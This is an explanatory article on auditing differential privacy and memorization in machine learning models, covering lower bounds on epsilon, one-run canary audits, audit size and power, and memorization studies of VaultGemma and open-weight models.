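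Because the definition covers every set of results, it also covers the set of models that would lead a particular attack to flag the payroll email as a member. If the email was in the training data, the probability of ending up with such a model is the attack's TPR. If it was not, the probability is the FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The two rates now refer to repeated training runs with and without one fixed record, not to many records in one model. The inequality applies to every possible attack, including those not yet invented. At an FPR of 1%, an ε of 1 limits the TPR to about 2.7%, and an ε of 4 limits it to about 55%.

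The same reasoning applies to the models that the attack does not flag. This gives a second inequality:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

### From error rates to a bound

An auditor who knows an attack's error rates can turn the first inequality around:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The second inequality gives a similar bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), which is higher for attacks that rarely miss a member. With a TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 20%, the first bound is 1.6 and the second is 6.7. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits privacy for whole users rather than single records, computes both bounds and keeps the larger.

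The auditor never knows the true rates, only how often the attack succeeded in a limited number of trials. A valid bound therefore uses the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The observed rates are 20% and 1%, which would give an ε of ln(20), or 3.0. The binomial distribution gives a lower limit of 17.6% for the TPR and an upper limit of 1.83% for the FPR, each with 97.5% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, so the audit establishes

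ε ≥ ln(0.176 / 0.0183) ≈ 2.3

This is an empirical lower bound on ε, the smallest value consistent with the attack's success at the stated confidence.

The calculation is valid only if the auditor chose the attack's threshold without looking at these 2,000 scores. In many published audits, the auditors instead tried many thresholds and reported the highest bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated this practice with a mechanism whose true privacy level they knew. In one setting, with 10,000 samples per group, the reported bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5%. An auditor who checked a claimed guarantee this way could wrongly conclude that about one in five correct implementations violates it.

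A simple way to avoid this bias is to choose the threshold on one part of the scores and compute the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a variant in which the auditor divides the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on each part, and tests each threshold on the other four parts at a stricter confidence level. The auditor can then report the highest of the five bounds. When the researchers repeated earlier audits that had this bias, the best valid method gave bounds 5% to 93% lower, partly because the valid methods are more cautious than necessary.

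### Training models by the thousand

The worked example is a many-run audit, in which the auditor makes one guess per trained model. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea brought this approach to machine learning in 2020, using canaries designed to affect the model as strongly as possible. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. With the original, valid way of choosing the threshold, the average lower bound on ε was 0.69 for a procedure with a proven ε of 4, and 0.94 for one with a proven ε of 8.

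Such a gap may arise because the attack is weak, the audit uses too few models, or the proof overstates how much the procedure leaks. Nasr, Song and colleagues investigated this in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) by giving the attacker different amounts of power. They audited DP-SGD, which adds Gaussian noise at every update. The lower bound came close to the proven value when the attacker could choose the whole dataset and left it empty apart from the canary. The proof was therefore nearly exact for that extreme case, but this result is little guide to how much DP-SGD leaks when it trains on ordinary data.

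Many-run audits also have a ceiling that depends only on the number of models. Suppose an attack is perfect, flagging all 1,000 models trained with the canary and none of the 1,000 trained without it. With 97.5% confidence, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, and the true TPR as low as 99.63%. The bound is therefore

ε ≥ ln(0.9963 / 0.0037) ≈ 5.6

Even if the true ε is infinite, this audit cannot establish a lower bound above 5.6. Raising the bound by 1 requires about 2.7 times as many models, so a perfect attack would need about 11,000 of each kind to establish a lower bound of 8.

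Nasr, Hayes and colleagues got round this ceiling in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) by using what they knew about the noise. Because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the attack's scores with and without the canary approximately form two bell curves of equal width. A single number μ, the distance between the curves in standard deviations, then describes the whole leak. The auditor estimates it as

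μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. In the worked example, the limits of 17.6% and 1.83% give μ ≥ 1.16. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to an ε of about 5.2, compared with 2.3 from the general inequality.

The Gaussian method gets a much higher bound from the same counts because the ratio between two shifted bell curves is most extreme in their tails. A very high score might be hundreds of times as probable with the canary as without it, but too rare to appear in 1,000 trials. The general inequality uses only the ratio the auditor observed, while the Gaussian method infers the larger ratios from the shape of the curves. If the scores do not follow this shape, the converted ε may be wrong. Dorseuil and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with a proven ε of 16 and obtained an average bound of 11.95 after correcting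 for threshold selection. Even a perfect attack would need more than half a million models of each kind to reach that value under the general inequality.

### A coin flip for every canary

Nobody can afford to train a large language model thousands of times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to obtain a valid bound from a single model:

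1. Prepare m canaries and flip a fair coin for each. If it lands heads, the canary goes into the training data. Otherwise it stays out.
2. Train one model on the ordinary data and the selected canaries.
3. Score every canary, for example by how much training lowered the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "in" for a fixed number of canaries with the highest scores and "out" for a fixed number with the lowest, and abstain on the rest.
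5. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If the procedure has privacy parameter ε and δ is zero, anything the auditor learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. The probability that a guess is correct is therefore at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4.

The guesses are all based on the same model, so they are not independent. If the model memorizes one canary, it may have less capacity for another. But the coin flips are independent, and the limit on the odds holds for each coin even after the auditor has seen the model and learned the results of all the earlier flips. Steinke and colleagues use this to prove that many correct guesses are no more likely than they would be if each guess were independently correct with the maximum probability the limit allows. The auditor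 can therefore compare the number of correct guesses with a binomial distribution.

Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 600 are correct. If ε were 0.30, each guess would be correct with a probability of at most 57.4%, and 600 or more correct guesses would occur in at most about 5% of audits. If ε were smaller, that many correct guesses would be even rarer. The audit therefore shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.30. An accuracy of exactly 60% corresponds to an ε of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The bound is lower because 1,000 guesses leave some uncertainty about the auditor's true accuracy.

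Random guessing would get 600 or more of 1,000 right about once in seven billion audits, so the model almost certainly leaks something. The bound is small because most guesses are only slightly better than coin flips. Abstaining on the less confident guesses can raise the bound if a few canaries leak much more than the rest. If 95 of the 100 most confident guesses were correct, an auditor who had decided beforehand to make only those 100 guesses could report ε ≥ 2.2. Including the other 900 guesses, of which 505 were correct, would lower the bound.

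The proof requires the coin flips. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for auditing finished models without them, but this gives up the random assignment that makes ordinary many-run and one-run audits valid.

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used 5,000 canaries and assumed that the auditor could see every update during training. The canaries were artificial updates rather than pictures, and each changed a different one of the model's weights. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy on test images only slightly, from 78% to 76%.

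### What δ allows

The binomial comparison is exact only if δ is zero. A positive δ permits rare failures in which the procedure reveals a canary's coin flip outright, whatever the value of ε. The auditor might therefore make some correct guesses that are not evidence of a larger ε. Steinke and colleagues prove that the expected number of these guesses is at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries.

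For 1,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of free guesses is 0.02, which has practically no effect on the bound of 0.30. The correction can matter much more if the auditor plants many canaries and guesses on few. Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and all are correct. If δ were zero, this would show that ε is at least 3.5. But if the auditor picked those 100 from 100,000 canaries and δ is 10⁻⁵, the expected number of free guesses could be as high as two. The average would be two if, for example, 5% of runs had 40 free guesses and the rest had none. Because the proof has to allow for this case, the bound falls to about 0.8.

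Planting more canaries therefore does not always improve the audit, even though it requires no extra training runs. Methods that calculate the probability of such failures from the known distribution of the noise do not have this problem.

### Why one run can miss a severe leak

A many-run audit can in principle get as close to the true ε as the auditor likes, given the right dataset, the best attack and enough models. One-run audits cannot always do this. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives three reasons and illustrates each with a simple algorithm. All three algorithms have an infinite ε, but even the best possible one-run audit of them does little better than guessing.

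One-run audits measure how exposed many canaries are, whereas ε depends on the most exposed record, so they can miss a severe leak of a single record. For example, an algorithm might publish one record chosen at random from its dataset. That completely exposes one person's record, but an auditor who used coin flips to decide which of 1,000 canaries to include learns the result of at most one flip and has to guess the rest. Abstaining on the other 999 does not help, because anyone can get a single guess right by luck.

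The second publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, 99 out of 100 one-run audits will find no leak. In a many-run audit, the leak would appear in about 1% of the runs, and with enough runs the audit's bound would keep rising.

In the third, each record is a 0 or a 1, and the algorithm publishes only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. An attacker who knows every record but one can work out the last from this answer, and DP is meant to protect against such an attacker. But a one-run auditor has flipped a coin for every record and does not know the others when guessing any one of them, so the answer does not help it guess. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference.

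Real training procedures are less extreme, but DP-SGD still adds together the effects of many examples in each update. Keinan and colleagues find that the resulting interference remains a serious obstacle. An auditor can reduce it by designing canaries that affect different weights, as in the experiment with artificial updates. This is harder with ordinary text, because many sentences affect the same weights.

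### Auditing the whole trade-off curve

Part of the gap arises because the binomial test assumes the worst procedure that a given ε allows, in which every guess is correct with the maximum probability. With Gaussian noise, most results reveal little about a canary and a few rare ones reveal a lot. Suppose a procedure with Gaussian noise has an ε of exactly 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The scores of included and excluded canaries are then about 0.92 standard deviations apart, and even the best attack that guesses on every canary is right only 68% of the time. In the binomial test, that accuracy corresponds to an ε of about 0.74, however many canaries the auditor uses. Guessing only on the canaries with the most extreme scores raises the bound but leaves fewer guesses to support it.

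Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, attribute the problem to describing the leak with a single pair of ε and δ values. The trade-off curve describes the leak more fully by giving the lowest possible false-negative rate (the share of members an attack misses) at every false-positive rate. For Gaussian noise, μ determines the whole curve.

*Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) applies this idea to one-run audits. The auditor starts from a proposed trade-off curve and calculates how many correct guesses it would allow. If the actual number is significantly higher, the procedure must leak more than that curve permits. The auditor finds the leakiest curve that the result rules out and converts it to ε.

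Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this audit and the original one-run audit on CIFAR-10, each 16 times. The original methods computed a bound for each of several numbers of guesses and kept the highest, which creates the same selection problem as choosing a threshold afterwards. Steinke and colleagues had acknowledged that this lowered the confidence of their results. For the corrected figures below, the number of guesses was chosen using half the canaries, and the bound was computed on the other half.

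| Proven ε | Steinke and colleagues, original | Corrected | Mahloujifar and colleagues, original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 2.69 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

The trade-off curve gives a higher bound in every row, but even the best corrected result is little more than half the proven value.

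Later methods use more of the information in the scores. Guessing only on the canaries with the most extreme scores changes the statistics, because the highest of 1,000 scores has a different distribution from a typical score. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this selection explicitly. In tests on basic Gaussian mechanisms, including one that uses a random subset of the data, its lower bounds came close to the known true values, while those from earlier one-run methods were much lower.

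*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses, which ignore how far a score exceeds the threshold. It fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then calculates the lowest ε compatible with both. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, this method gave a bound of about 6.7, the trade-off-curve method 4.7, and the original one-run audit 3.3.

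This improvement also assumes that the auditor sees every update during training, that the canary always has the largest effect DP-SGD permits, and that the ordinary training data does not push the model in the canary's direction. An artificial canary can satisfy the second assumption by design, and Agrawal and colleagues checked the third experimentally. If the assumptions fail, the stated confidence may be wrong.

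An auditor who sees only the finished model has a harder task. For this case, *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) uses synthetic canaries that have as little as possible in common and a training task in which the model learns random pairings. On image and language tasks, its bounds from one training run matched those of audits that trained thousands of models. The basic version replaces the real training data with an artificial dataset, so it can show whether the training code adds enough noise but not how exposed the company's emails are. A second version trains the model on the real task and the audit task together, which slightly reduces performance.

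### What a low bound leaves open

A lower bound is most informative when it is higher than the ε a developer claims, because the claim is then false, at the stated confidence, if the audit's assumptions hold. This can happen even when the developer has a mathematical proof, since the proof may contain a mistake or the software may not do what the proof assumes. Xiang, Wang and Wang mention badly handled random seeds and rounding errors as examples. Agrawal and colleagues report that their method detected violations that earlier one-run audits missed because those audits produced bounds that were too low.

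A bound below the claimed ε does not confirm the claim. Steinke and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of 4. If the proof and the software were correct, the true value could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 4, but only the proof set the upper limit. If the software had added too little noise, the true ε could have been 10 and the audit might still have given 1.8.

A different attack can also change the bound for the same training procedure. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, audited image classifiers using only the finished models. The usual attack sorts canaries by a score such as the loss, while theirs also estimates the score each canary would have had if the model had not trained on it. In one setting, this raised the average bound from 0.10 to 0.27, though the actual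 leakage may be higher still.

A company that trains its writing assistant without DP has no proven upper bound on ε. Suppose its auditor plants 1,000 canaries by coin flip and guesses 520 correctly. Random guessing would get at least 520 right in about 11% of audits, so the lower bound on ε is zero. This result is consistent with a model that has memorized nothing, but also with one that has memorized only the payroll email and gives the number to anyone who types the email's opening words.

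## How large must an audit be to detect a leak?

The auditor who guessed 520 of 1,000 canaries correctly found no significant leak. How reassuring this result is depends on the audit's power. An audit with 1,000 guesses would detect the leak about 93% of the time if the attack's true accuracy were 55%, but only about 15% of the time if it were 51%. An auditor can calculate these figures before training starts and plant enough canaries to make a null result informative.

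### Planning the number of canaries

Calculating the size of an audit starts with choosing which kind of leak it should detect. A model that reveals a little about every email needs a different audit from one that reveals a single payroll number in full.

Next, the auditor estimates how well the attack would do if that leak existed. This depends heavily on the canaries, and a larger audit can't make up for a poor choice. *Canaries in the Bank* audits Private Evolution, a way of producing synthetic text in which users' devices vote for the candidate texts closest to their own records, and noise hides each user's votes. The method had a proven ε of about 1.7. The audit simulated a million trials with the audited user in the pool and a million without. When the canaries were ordinary text, the best attacks gave lower bounds on ε of 0.56 for Yelp reviews and 0.68 for tweets, while random strings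 gave about 1.1. With so many trials, chance explains little of the difference. An auditor who planned for the random-string result would overestimate the audit's power to detect leaks of ordinary text.

The auditor then chooses a false-alarm rate and a power, and these determine the number of guesses. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, an attack with accuracy a needs about

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5))²

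The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 20% of the time. For a = 0.55, the formula gives about 620 guesses. Random guessing would get 310 of these right on average, and 331 or more about 5% of the time. An attack with 55% accuracy would average 341 correct and reach 331 about 80% of the time.

| True accuracy of the attack | Guesses needed for 80% power | Power with 100 guesses | Power with 1,000 guesses |
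|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 7% | 15% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 10% | 34% |
| 55% | 620 | 24% | 93% |
| 60% | 150 | 62% | Almost 100% |

Halving the attack's advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of guesses needed to detect a leak. If the auditor guesses on every canary, the audit needs as many canaries as guesses.

The auditor can also trade false alarms for power. With the same 620 guesses, accepting 20% false alarms raises the power to 95%.

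An audit also needs fewer canaries if it uses the scores themselves, as Agrawal and colleagues do. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, comparing their averages takes about 390 canaries instead of 620.

### Leaks that affect few records

If a model memorizes one canary in 1,000, the training data must include about 3,000 canaries, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance that the model memorizes at least one. An auditor who flips a coin to decide whether to include each canary has to prepare about 6,000, because about half are left out of the training data.

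An audit can include a memorized canary and still fail to detect it. If the auditor guesses on every canary, one memorized canary in 1,000 raises the accuracy from 50% to only 50.05%, and the formula then requires about 6.2 million guesses. Guessing "in" for only the five highest-scoring canaries works much better. Five correct guesses out of five happen by chance about 3% of the time. If memorized canaries always score highest, this test has a power of about 80% with 12,000 canaries, about 6,000 of them in the training data.

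Exposure can do even better, because a single canary can provide strong evidence. Among 3,000 unmemorized canaries, the highest exposure exceeds 15.8 bits only 5% of the time. A fully memorized nine-digit number has an exposure of 29.9 bits, well above that threshold. A four-digit code can't exceed 13.3 bits, so even perfect memorization of one code would not be significant among 3,000. Giving each canary a longer random part can therefore reduce the number of canaries needed by thousands.

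### A complete leak that passed

*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a system of AI agents that designs algorithms, writes proofs about them and implements them. One task was to publish phrases that many users had written, while satisfying differential privacy. The system also audited its own code with the one-run method. Kulkarni reproduces the resulting paper unedited and advises caution about its exact numbers.

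The audit used 200 artificial users and guessed which of them were in the data by counting how many of each user's phrases appeared in the output. For each claimed ε value (1, 4 and 8), it got 160 or 161 of 300 guesses right over three runs. This is not significantly better than chance, and all three versions passed.

Algorithmist also tested a deliberately broken version that added no noise and so had no privacy protection. All 100 guesses were correct, but the p-value was 0.168, so the test did not reject the claim that ε was 4.

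The reason is that an ε of 4 is a weak guarantee. Under the one-run formula, each guess can be correct with a probability of up to 0.982. Even if the guarantee holds, 100 guesses could therefore all be correct with a probability of 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 0.163. The allowance for δ adds about 0.005, for a total of 0.168.

The same 100 guesses are overwhelming evidence that the broken version leaks something, since random guessing would do as well only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But no result from 100 guesses could have rejected an ε of 4. The size an audit needs therefore depends on whether the auditor wants to detect any leak or only a leak larger than the developer promised. Rejecting an ε of 4 would have taken about 170 guesses if all were correct, or about 270 with one mistake. The paper recommends at least 2,000 canaries, which allows for an imperfect attack.

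The broken version served as a positive control, a system known to leak, which the audit should catch. Auditors should run such a test first, because a pass is weak evidence if a system with no protection would also pass. Here, three perfect runs together would have been enough to reject the claim, but no single run could have been.

A positive control should also include weaker leaks. Removing all the noise made guessing easy. With the noise intact, a single user added only about 0.1 to a phrase's count, and a phrase needed a noisy count of about 13 to be published, so one user's presence almost never changed the output. An auditor could run the same code with a half or a tenth of the intended noise to find the smallest violation that the audit reliably detects. The company with the writing assistant could plant some canaries 100 times, others ten times and others once.

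Some violations are too small for any practical audit to detect. Algorithmist also checked a published privacy proof and found an error, with an example in which one user's influence on the counts was 1.032 although the proof allowed at most 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, detecting the extra 3.2% with 5% false alarms and 80% power would take about 24,000 runs, half with the user and half without, even with the best possible attack.

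### Why more canaries may add little

The formula assumes that the attack's accuracy stays the same as the number of canaries grows. In a one-run audit, the accuracy may not stay the same, because of the interference that Keinan and colleagues describe.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, explain how it arises. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the model's loss on the other, so the auditor finds it harder to tell whether the second was in the data. For a simple linear model, they prove that training on the first canary changes the loss on the second by an amount proportional to

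x₁ᵀ K⁻¹ x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are lists of numbers describing the two canaries, and K is a matrix computed from the ordinary training data. The interference disappears if this product is zero, which roughly means that the canaries have nothing in common that the model could learn.

A simplified calculation shows how interference between canaries limits an audit. Suppose that training on a canary raises its score by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough for 55% accuracy. Suppose also that every other canary in the training data randomly raises or lowers that score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 620 canaries, these shifts reduce the audit's power from 80% to about 47%. The power is about 62% with 6,200 canaries and about 64% with 62,000. More canaries would not raise it further, because each new one adds as much noise to the other scores as it adds evidence.

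Canaries also take up space in the training data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, ten copies of each of 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails. Repeating the strangest canaries many times made the model worse at predicting ordinary emails. The researchers used this many canaries to get statistically clear results, and expect developers of real products might prefer fewer.

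Schwarzschild and colleagues found that extra canaries can also raise one another's exposure. In one of their small models, canaries that appeared twice were detectable only when the same run contained more frequent ones. An auditor who estimates the attack's success from a pilot with many heavily repeated canaries may therefore plan an audit too small to detect leaks of rare secrets.

### Designing better canaries

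Since more canaries may not help, researchers have tried to improve each one. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with 1,000 images and repeatedly train a small model on a random half of them. After each round, they calculate how changing each pixel would affect the gap between the model's loss on the included images and on the excluded ones. They then adjust the pixels to widen the gap.

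The resulting canaries also worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD. For an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, they raised the average lower bound on ε from 0.41 with ordinary images to 0.73. For a classifier first trained on public images, they raised it from 0.69 to 1.21. But the highest average bound in any experiment at this privacy level was 1.48, less than a fifth of the proven value. When the proven ε was 1 or 2, the improvement was inconsistent, probably because the added noise hid most of the signal.

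Dagréou and colleagues designed a method, IBIS, to reduce interference directly. It selects training images that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect one another's, then adjusts the images to keep the model's internal representations of them as unrelated as possible. In a test with 1,000 canaries and no differential privacy, this last requirement reduced interference about tenfold and raised the TPR at 5% FPR from 11% to 31%. If the auditor guesses "in" for every canary above the threshold and "out" for the rest, accuracy rises from 53% to 63%. By the formula above, the audit then needs about 90 guesses instead of about 1,700.

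In the same test, the TPR was 5% for ordinary images, no better than guessing, and 15% for Boglioni and colleagues' canaries. IBIS took 1.2 hours to make its canaries, compared with a reported 96 to 120 hours for the earlier method. However, the two sets of canaries gave similar results when Dagréou and colleagues used them to audit differential privacy.

An average TPR can also overstate what a single audit will find. Over 15 runs, the TPR of the IBIS canaries averaged 31% but fell as low as 17%, and a developer usually runs only one audit. Both studies used images, whose pixels an algorithm can change by tiny amounts. It can't change words that gradually, so these methods don't carry over directly to a company's emails.

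### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a leak after a null result. Suppose 2,000 companies each have a writing assistant, and half of the assistants have a leak of the size the auditor planned for, while the rest have none. An audit with a 5% false alarm rate clears 950 of the 1,000 assistants without a leak. If its power is 80%, it also clears 200 of the 1,000 that leak. Of the 1,150 assistants with a null result, 200 leak, so a null result lowers the probability of a leak from 50% to about 17%.

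If the power is only 10%, the audit clears 900 of the leaking assistants as well as the 950 sound ones. The probability that a cleared assistant leaks is still about 49%, so the company learns almost nothing from the null result. An audit with 100 guesses has about this much power when the attack guesses correctly 52% of the time.

In general, a null result multiplies the odds of a leak by

(1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

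This ratio is 0.21 for the first audit and 0.95 for the second. The final probability of a leak also depends on the probability assigned before the audit. A company that trained a model on its email for ten passes without any privacy protection might reasonably start at 90%, and a null result from the first audit, the stronger of the two, would lower that to about 65%. Lowering the probability from 50% to below 1% requires an audit with power above 99%, which takes about 1,600 guesses for an attack with 55% accuracy.

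These probabilities apply only to a leak of the stated size. If the probability of a leak is 50% before the audit, a null result from 620 guesses lowers it to 17% for a leak that gives 55% accuracy, but only to 48% for one that gives 51% accuracy.

### A limit on the attack is not a limit on the leak

A large audit can put a tight upper limit on how well its own attack works, but an upper limit on leakage has to hold for every attack, including ones the auditor did not try. Suppose an attack guesses correctly 520 times out of 1,000. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the attack's average accuracy on such canaries is below about 54.6%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.18 by the formula for one-run audits. This does not show that the model's ε is below 0.18, because a different attack on the same model might be right 90% of the time.

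For example, *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) audits PrivDPR, a method for publishing graphs, such as networks of people and their connections, with a claimed privacy guarantee. For one pair of input graphs, counting the connections in the published graphs showed that the method violated its guarantee. Two other statistics for the same pair showed no violation. An auditor who used only those two could have measured their success to any precision and still missed the violation.

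If the attack might be unable to detect a leak, a null result is limited evidence that there is none, however large the audit. Suppose the auditor starts from even odds of a leak and thinks there is also an even chance that the attack can't detect this kind of leak. With 620 guesses, the overall power is then about 43% instead of 80%, and a null result lowers the probability of a leak to 38% instead of 17%. Even with unlimited canaries and no interference, a null result would lower it only to 33%.

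## What if the audit tests the wrong secrets or uses too weak an attack?

Even a large audit can miss leaks if it tests the wrong secrets or uses too weak an attack. Google and university researchers each audited the same language model and got very different results, mainly because they tested different text.

### Two audits of VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier model, Gemma 2. To measure memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, took about one million samples from across the training data's sources. They gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and compared its output with the next 50. They also counted approximate matches, in which up to 10% of the tokens differed. This test detected memorization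 in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy, but none in VaultGemma.

The test detected memorization in the other Gemma models, which served as positive controls. If the samples were drawn at random from the training data, VaultGemma's extractable share is below about 3 in a million by the rule of three. But 13 trillion tokens contain about 130 billion separate 100-token passages, so up to 390,000 of them could still be extractable.

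Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used prompts and continuations of the same length but chose text that a model was more likely to have memorized. They took 14,460 passages from a benchmark based on the Pile. They report that each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile and that its first half is always followed there by the same text.

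| Model | Trained with differential privacy | Reproduced exactly in one greedy attempt | Reproduced exactly within five sampled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | Not reported |

When the researchers required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the passages, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that DP-SGD reduces memorization without eliminating it. The size of the reduction is less clear, because Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as VaultGemma and larger models generally memorize more.

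### Why both results can hold

If one in 1,000 of Google's million samples had been as easy to extract as the benchmark passages, Google should have found about 76 exact matches. It found none, which is plausible only if the expected number was about three or less, so such passages must have made up less than about one in 25,000 of the samples.

They may well be that rare, because the benchmark's creators selected for passages that models memorize. They compiled it for a contest, Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), which describes the examples as "designed to be somewhat easy-to-extract". They kept only passages that a language model had already reproduced exactly from a prompt of some length. The 7.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary training text, or even for repeated text in general.

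Diwan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to repetition. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each 1,024-token sequence separately, even if two sequences are identical, so it gives weaker protection to text that appears many times. But researchers disagree about how often the benchmark passages occur. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* describes them as "1-eidetic", meaning each occurs in only one training example. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports the same for the 1,000 passages it used.

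These counts are from the Pile, but VaultGemma's memorization depends on how often a passage occurred in Google's own data. One output that Diwan and colleagues published is the second half of a cryptographic hash, which no model could compute from the first half. The hash is part of a code snippet that web developers paste into their pages to load a popular software library, so Google's training data probably contained it many times.

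Diwan and colleagues had no access to that data, so they could not check which passages it contained. If some passages were missing, VaultGemma reproduced more than 7.6% of those it had trained on. The study also had no matched controls, so some of the matches may be ordinary predictions, and the share due to memorization would then be lower.

Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is". In two cases, a web search confirmed that the output contained a real person's details. They do not regard this as calibrated evidence of memorization. The prompts combined six templates with ten first names, so at most 60 were different, and the repeats added no information because greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt.

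The employee in the payroll example would learn little from either audit. Google sampled text of every kind, and the benchmark consists of text that is easy for models to memorize, much of it probably public boilerplate.

### Records that an average hides

An audit of the right population can still miss a leak if it reports only an average. The TPR at a low FPR is more informative than average accuracy, but it is still an average over all members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much leakage this average can miss in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. With so many models, they could calculate a separate TPR for each photograph by comparing models trained on it with models that were not.

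At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 4% of members overall. For the most vulnerable photograph, its true-positive rate was 99.9%. The photographs most at risk were often mislabeled or unusual, such as a picture of people labeled "truck" or a picture of a boat on land.

Testing more records can make this problem worse. Aerni and colleagues describe a "name and shame" program that publishes only whether one particular person's record is in the data, so it fully exposes that person and no one else. When an auditor averages over all the records, any attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most about one divided by the number of records. This limit is about one percentage point with 100 records and practically undetectable with a million, so the program looks safer as the auditor adds records, even though it still exposes that person.

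### Whole books behind a low average

Average extraction rates can similarly hide the memorization of entire works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

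In a random sample from Books3, only about 0.6% of passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the same model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the Harry Potter novel, but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Given the first few words of the first chapter, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel.

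An auditor who tested 1,000 random passages from Books3 would find about six extractable ones. If the books are of similar length, the chance that the sample includes any passage from *1984* is about 0.5%. At a company, the equivalent of a heavily memorized book might be one person's file that colleagues copied into dozens of emails. An auditor can look for such cases by calculating a separate extraction rate for each person or document.

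The auditor also can't predict a work's rate from the model's size. Larger models generally memorize more, but passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 0.26% of *Sandman Slim* for Pythia 12B and 0.12% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Cooper and colleagues also tried prompts of up to 800 tokens on several books. The share of each book that they could extract kept rising as the prompts got longer, although more slowly, and they still could not extract many passages. An audit that uses only 50-token prompts, as both VaultGemma audits did, can miss text that an attacker with more of the original document could extract.

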